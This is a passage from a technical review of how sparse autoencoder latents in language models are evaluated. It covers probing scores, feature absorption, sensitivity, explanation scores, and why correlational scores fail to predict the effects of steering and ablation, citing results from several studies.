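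F1 is a poor summary of this test. An SAE with one latent per word, such as a single latent for every sense of "space", would give the same top latent in all 1,112 pairs. It would have the fault that the test is meant to detect, but its F1 would be 0.67. The fault would show in the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents, which would be 0. But an SAE that activates at random does almost perfectly on that share, which is why Minegishi and colleagues recommend looking at all the measures together. The test also uses only the strongest latent on each word, which may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

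### Splitting and absorption

A latent can also miss cases of its own concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are beyond dispute. They compared Gemma Scope SAEs with logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and no SAE's first-letter latents matched the regression's F1.

One reason a latent misses cases is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several latents. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each misses the other's words, so a probe for "starts with L" works better with both. In clear cases like this one, adding the second latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since both latents are easy to interpret and the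 distinction may be useful.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short" instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. This is how latent 1085 has absorbed the first-letter information.

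SAE training rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" has direction $p$ and "short" has direction $c$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is $p + c$, and the SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first solution uses two latents whose values add up to 2. The second uses one latent, which points in the combined direction and has the value 1.41. The second solution is sparser, whether training limits the number of active latents or penalizes the sum of their values. It works only because every "short" starts with S, so the SAE never has to represent the direction $c$ without $p$.

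Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features, one present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. But when one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's cases (5% out of 25%).

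The effect on F1 depends on how many other latents the missed cases are spread over. The table gives scores calculated for hypothetical latents that have no false alarms, assuming the probe selects the best latents available.

| What the SAE has learned | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One latent that covers every case | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting: one latent covers 70% of cases, another 30% | 0.82 | 1 |
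| Absorption: one other latent takes 20% of cases | 0.89 | 1 |
| Absorption: 100 other latents take 0.2% of cases each | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A probe on five latents can compensate for splitting or for absorption by a single frequent latent, and you can't tell from a rise in F1 which one occurred. It barely helps when latents for a hundred rare words absorb the concept, because the four extra latents recover only 0.8% of the cases. F1 can therefore stay flat from k = 1 to k = 5 either because one latent captures the concept or because the cases it misses are spread over too many latents for the probe to recover.

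Absorption is even harder to detect in whole texts than in single words. If a concept appears on ten tokens of a review and the latent has an independent 20% chance of missing each one, it misses all ten in about one of every ten million reviews. Any probe that pools over tokens would still classify nearly every review correctly. The average activation would fall by 20%, and W1 would fall with it, but readers would have no reason to attribute the lower W1 to missed cases.

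To measure absorption directly, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which the regression correctly identified the first letter but none of the SAE's latents for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, aligned with the regression's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed information.

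Sparsity also affects which errors a latent makes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Both kinds of latent can have the same F1. Latent 6510's score of 0.81, for example, could come from a latent that never fires wrongly but misses 32% of cases, or from one that catches every case but is wrong 32% of the times it fires.

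### Sensitivity without labels

First letters are easy to label, but most latents have no matching labeled dataset. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) work without one. They collect 15 short passages that activate a latent and ask GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

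To check whether the generated passages resembled a latent's examples, human judges compared 102 passages with the examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The sample was small and at least one author helped with the ratings, but only one of the 62 generated passages was rated "unrelated", so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures.

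Some latents that are easy to describe have low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues tested latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, and 1,347 of those tested had explanation scores of at least 0.9, meaning that a short description predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

Average sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The same decline appeared across the seven designs in SAEBench's collection, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption could be part of the cause, because wider SAEs have more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones, but the study didn't test this.

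The averages cover only part of each SAE because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so the true gap between the widths could be bigger or smaller.

Sensitivity differs from recall in a probing task. The "love" latent from the first section could have a sensitivity of 1 even if it missed most positive reviews. False positives also don't lower sensitivity, so a latent that fires on every input would get a perfect score.

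### When explanation scores and probing disagree

Automated explanation scores don't depend on a labelled concept either. One language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a second uses that description to predict which new passages will activate the latent.

Explanation scores can miss the same gaps as probing. The test's passages that don't activate the latent are usually chosen at random, so few contain the concept. If a latent fires on only half of harmful requests, the test will include many of the requests that activate it and almost none of those it misses. That would explain how latents with excellent explanation scores can have poor sensitivity.

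Explanation scores and probing can also respond differently to a change in the SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions of a model's activations, mostly at a few token positions. In many models, these values make a single direction account for more than 90% of the variance. TopK SAEs rebuild that direction from dozens of latents, which differ from one training run to the next. These latents are often among those whose removal most damages the model's predictions. To address this, Delisle and Tan use a method they call bypass, in which they remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

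The table shows their results for Pythia-1.4B, with explanation scores given as AUROC. One language model wrote the descriptions and another tested them, with Qwen and Mistral swapping roles between runs.

| Measure | Standard SAE | With bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score, 100 most important latents, Qwen describes | 0.551 | 0.732 |
| Explanation score, 100 most important latents, Mistral describes | 0.669 | 0.743 |
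| Explanation score, 100 random latents, Qwen describes | 0.773 | 0.755 |
| Explanation score, 100 random latents, Mistral describes | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| Probing accuracy, k = 20 | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Probing accuracy, k = 1 | 56.4% | 58.2% |

The rise from 0.551 to 0.732 is large, whereas probing accuracy at k = 20, averaged over four datasets, changed by less than one point on each of the eight models. But the scores for random latents hardly changed, so the typical latent was about as easy to describe as before. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that probing misses improvements in interpretability. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, bypass lowered the explanation scores of the most important latents.

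The disagreement arises mainly because the two measures were applied to different latents. Delisle and Tan chose latents for the explanation test by how much damage removing them causes, and latents for the probe by how well their firing predicts the label. Probes on the dominant direction alone averaged between 38% and 40% accuracy across the four tasks, close to guessing, while probes on the whole activation averaged between 79% and 86%. Latents that mainly rebuild this direction are therefore unlikely to be selected for the probe, so replacing them barely affects its accuracy. Probing can thus miss a serious problem in the latents that matter most to the model.

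The change of less than one point also depends on the settings. With a single latent, Delisle and Tan found changes from a 2.6-point loss on GPT-2 to a 1.8-point gain on Qwen-2.5-7B. When probes with 20 latents used only the last token instead of the average over tokens, accuracy on Pythia-160M rose by 5.9 points.

Explanation scores are no more definitive than probing scores, because they also depend on which latents the average covers. Quirke and colleagues trained transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1, to stop them from storing unrelated information in weak activations. This raised the average explanation score when every latent counted equally. But when latents were weighted by how often they fired, the binary transcoders often scored lower than ordinary ones, because they had more latents with no clear meaning that fired very often.

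### What probing was meant to test

A defender of probing could reply that most of these criticisms fault it for failing to do something it wasn't designed to do. Researchers developed probes to find out whether a model represents a known property, and where. On this view, a French probe succeeds if it finds a latent that separates French from other languages, whatever else that latent responds to. SAEBench is consistent with this view, since it measures interpretability separately from probing.

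The reply is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from a score. A high F1 at k = 1 on held-out texts supports the claim that the label can be read from one latent in similar texts. A high F1 at k = 5 supports the claim that it can be read from a small group of latents. If the scores also pass the checks for noise and random features, they can show that one SAE makes a given set of concepts easier to read than another.

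Probing F1 and Wasserstein distance can't support the claim that a latent means "French", or that French is absent when the latent is inactive. Gurnee and colleagues used probing to find promising neurons, then examined those neurons' activations on larger collections of text. Even then, they did not think they could show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one feature.

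## Whether a feature that separates the classes affects the model's output

A model may make no use of a latent that fires on all French text and on nothing else. Researchers test whether the model uses a latent by editing activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation. Ablation removes the latent's contribution by setting its value to zero. Both take time, so researchers often choose which latents to edit by how well they track a concept, assuming that such latents also affect the output.

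### Why F1 and W1 can't answer the question

The argument against that assumption has two premises and a conclusion.

1. F1 and W1 depend only on the latent's values and the labels of the texts in the dataset.
2. Two models can have the same activations on all of those texts, and even the same outputs, yet respond differently when someone edits an activation into a state that none of the texts produces.
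3. Those two models have the same F1 and W1, but steering or ablation affects them differently. Neither score therefore determines the effect.

For example, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, (2, 2) for every positive review and (0, 0) for every negative one. A latent equal to the first number has an F1 of 1 and a W1 of 2. The model's output is a score for how strongly it favors writing "recommended". The three models below compute that score differently in their later layers.

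| Model | Output score | Positive review | Negative review | Positive review, latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second number | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | First number | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Twice the second number minus the first | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Ablation changes (2, 2) to (0, 2), a pair that no review produces. The three models give identical outputs on every review, but ablation has no effect in model A, removes the preference in model B and doubles it in model C. Similar formulas could produce an effect of any size in either direction.

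A more varied dataset would reveal the difference in the models' outputs, but not in F1 or W1, because neither score uses the output. Replacing the weights of every layer after the SAE with random numbers would change neither score. PolySAE's steering test therefore provided evidence about causal quality that its F1 and W1 could not.

### The effect of a small edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, extend the argument to scores that do use the output. They write $H$ for the activations that a prompt produces, $F(H)$ for the output (the log-probability of the right answer) and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit. The quantity they want to know is

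$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in $H$. Multiplying it by the edit and averaging over prompts gives a first-order estimate of the edit's effect on the output, which is accurate for small edits but less so for large ones. Guo and colleagues call this estimate the intervention attribution. Anyone who can run the model can compute it with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used to get gradients during training.

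Their first proposition applies when the gradients are unknown. If the average edit isn't a combination of the differences between activations in the dataset, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with every value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. In the review example, all the differences point along (1, 1), while ablation changes only the first number. The proof adds a term to the output function that is zero on every observed activation but not along the edit. Models A, B and C differ by such a term. The proof assumes that nothing else rules out such functions.

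In the experiments, over 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the span of the observed differences between prompts. This is partly because Guo and colleagues compared at most 11 prompts at a time. The differences among 11 prompts span at most 10 directions, while a GPT-2 activation has 768 dimensions. With more prompts, the outputs could provide more information about $\alpha$.

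Guo and colleagues list class-mean differences, correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients among the scores the proposition covers. The result applies directly to W1 for any latent whose cumulative curves don't cross, because W1 then equals the absolute class-mean difference. It also applies to F1, and to W1 for other latents, because both scores depend only on the activations and labels, whatever the later layers would do with an edited activation.

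### Three ways for a probe to misjudge an edit

F1 and W1 don't predict how much an edit will change the output, but a linear regression can. Guo and colleagues regress the output on the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction, then multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to that component. They call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho$, and prove that it differs from the first-order effect by exactly three terms:

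$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The first term, $s$, is the Stein residual. It arises when the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average sensitivity at the individual prompts. If the activations are −1 and 1 and the output is $x^3$, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both.

The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises because other numbers vary with the latent across prompts, but the edit doesn't change them. In model A, the two numbers always rise together, so the regression implies that raising the first by 1 raises the output by 1, when the true effect is 0.

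The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so $e$ is zero. Ablation removes more on prompts where the latent is strongly active, so $e$ can be nonzero. For example, if the activations are 0 and 2 and the output is $x^2/4$, ablation has a probe-implied change of −0.5 and a first-order effect of −1.

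In that last example, the probe's prediction happens to be correct for the full ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and doesn't change on the rest, an average change of −0.5. The first-order effect overestimates the change because the slope at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but only making the edit and measuring the output can show which is more accurate.

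### Results in four language models

Guo and colleagues made such edits in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving a word's opposite or last letter, and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 to test them. For most analyses they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe mostly detects differences between answers.

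One test steered along the ten latents per task with the largest probe coefficients. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect per unit of steering, and its sign was opposite to the first-order effect computed from gradients for 21% to 50% of latents, depending on the model. The first-order effect matched the sign of the real effect in all 380 cases and its size almost exactly. But these steering steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the test mainly confirmed that the gradients were correct.

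When the step was as large as the latent's maximum activation, the first-order effect had the right sign in 93% to 98% of cases, and the coefficient did in 50% to 83%. At five times that step size, the first-order effect was off by more than half its own value in 39% to 74% of cases.

The next test ablated one latent at a time. Sign agreement covers only ablations that had some effect.

| Prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
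|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with real effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with real effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement is below the 50% expected from random guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. The low percentages therefore come mainly from effects the probe missed, rather than effects whose direction it got wrong.

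Averaging over tokens, as SAEBench does, nearly eliminates these zero predictions. But the averaged probes still differed in sign from the first-order effect for 16% to 54% of latents, averaged across tasks, depending on the model and the type of average. The figure was close to 50% for both Gemma models, so the probe's sign was almost useless for predicting the sign of the effect.

For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a method that scores latents from observed activations and outputs, selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent was a large edit but raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent, an edit a quarter of the size, raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

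Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to beat FDFI on the task. Only one combination of model and task qualified, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. On an Italian prompt from the same task, ablating ten latents together lowered the answer's probability even though the gradients predicted a rise.

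### Which scores find latents that matter

A score could still help predict the effect of an edit even if it doesn't determine that effect. Guo and colleagues compared several methods of selecting up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on prompts that most of the methods hadn't used for selection. For the class-mean difference and the rank test, the two classes were the prompts whose output values fell in the top and bottom thirds. The table gives the average size of the change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations. The middle two rows were calculated for this report from the published differences between methods.

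| Selected by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | 0.467 | 0.511 | 2.165 | 0.310 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.136 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.074 |
| Rank test | 0.052 | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The rank test orders latents in much the same way as AUROC, but ablating latents chosen by mean difference had effects two to three times as large as ablating those chosen by the rank test. This is probably because mean difference favours latents with large values, and ablating these makes a bigger edit. W1 also favours such latents, so it may predict the effects of ablation better than AUROC does. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't include W1.

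Selecting by first-order effect worked best on three models and tied with mean difference on Gemma-2-2B. Its average lead over mean difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Llama figures come from only three tasks. A larger change isn't always better, since the right change depends on the purpose of the edit.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that activation statistics help identify latents that affect the model's output. It decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE latents and ablated different selections of them. Ablating latents chosen partly by their activations changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating those best aligned with the probe's direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents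 only by their top statistical scores is suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks. But it also found that latents similar to the probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so a probe can still help find candidates for steering.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers had found the same gap before SAEs became common. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from BERT's activations, and repeated this until no such classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

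| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing the property didn't hurt word prediction. The probe for named entities beat that baseline by only 7 points, yet removing the property lowered word prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across all six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on word prediction was 0.09, though six properties are too few for a precise estimate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 by removing attention heads,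 the components that move information between tokens.

In this test, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore make some use of this information when it has to rely on context. The method leaves in place any information about the target that a linear classifier can't detect, and it may remove other properties correlated with the target.

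A model may use a concept even if ablating it has little effect on the output. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, with probe accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. If an SAE splits a concept over several latents, ablating one of them may also have little effect because the others still carry the concept.

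### Latents that detect words and latents that produce them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both the input and output roles of individual latents. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it were fed directly into the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much steering with the latent raises the probability of tokens on the list.

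One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Across 6,800 randomly chosen latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had high values of both scores. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Many SAE comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, so few of the latents they test are likely to be good for steering as measured by output score. The input score isn't a probing score, but both measure what a latent responds to rather than how it affects the output. The output score could miss latents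 that influence the model's reasoning without promoting particular words.

Arad and colleagues then filtered latents by output score on AxBench, a steering benchmark. They report scores two to three times as high as earlier SAE results, but part of that gain came from rerunning the benchmark. In their own runs, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept, which may leave an easier set.

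### When a latent doesn't need to be causal

A latent used only to monitor or classify texts needs to stay accurate on new kinds of text, but it doesn't have to affect the model's output. If it identifies French documents correctly, it can sort them whether or not the model uses it to write French. The same is true of supervised probes on the raw activations.

Using a latent to monitor what a model is about to do is riskier. In model A, the latent predicts the output perfectly on ordinary reviews because the activation's two numbers always match. If a sarcastic review produced the activation (2, 0), the latent would still indicate a recommendation, but the model's output score would be 0. Before relying on such a latent, researchers need to test it on texts unlike those in the original dataset and compare its values with the model's outputs, not only with the labels.
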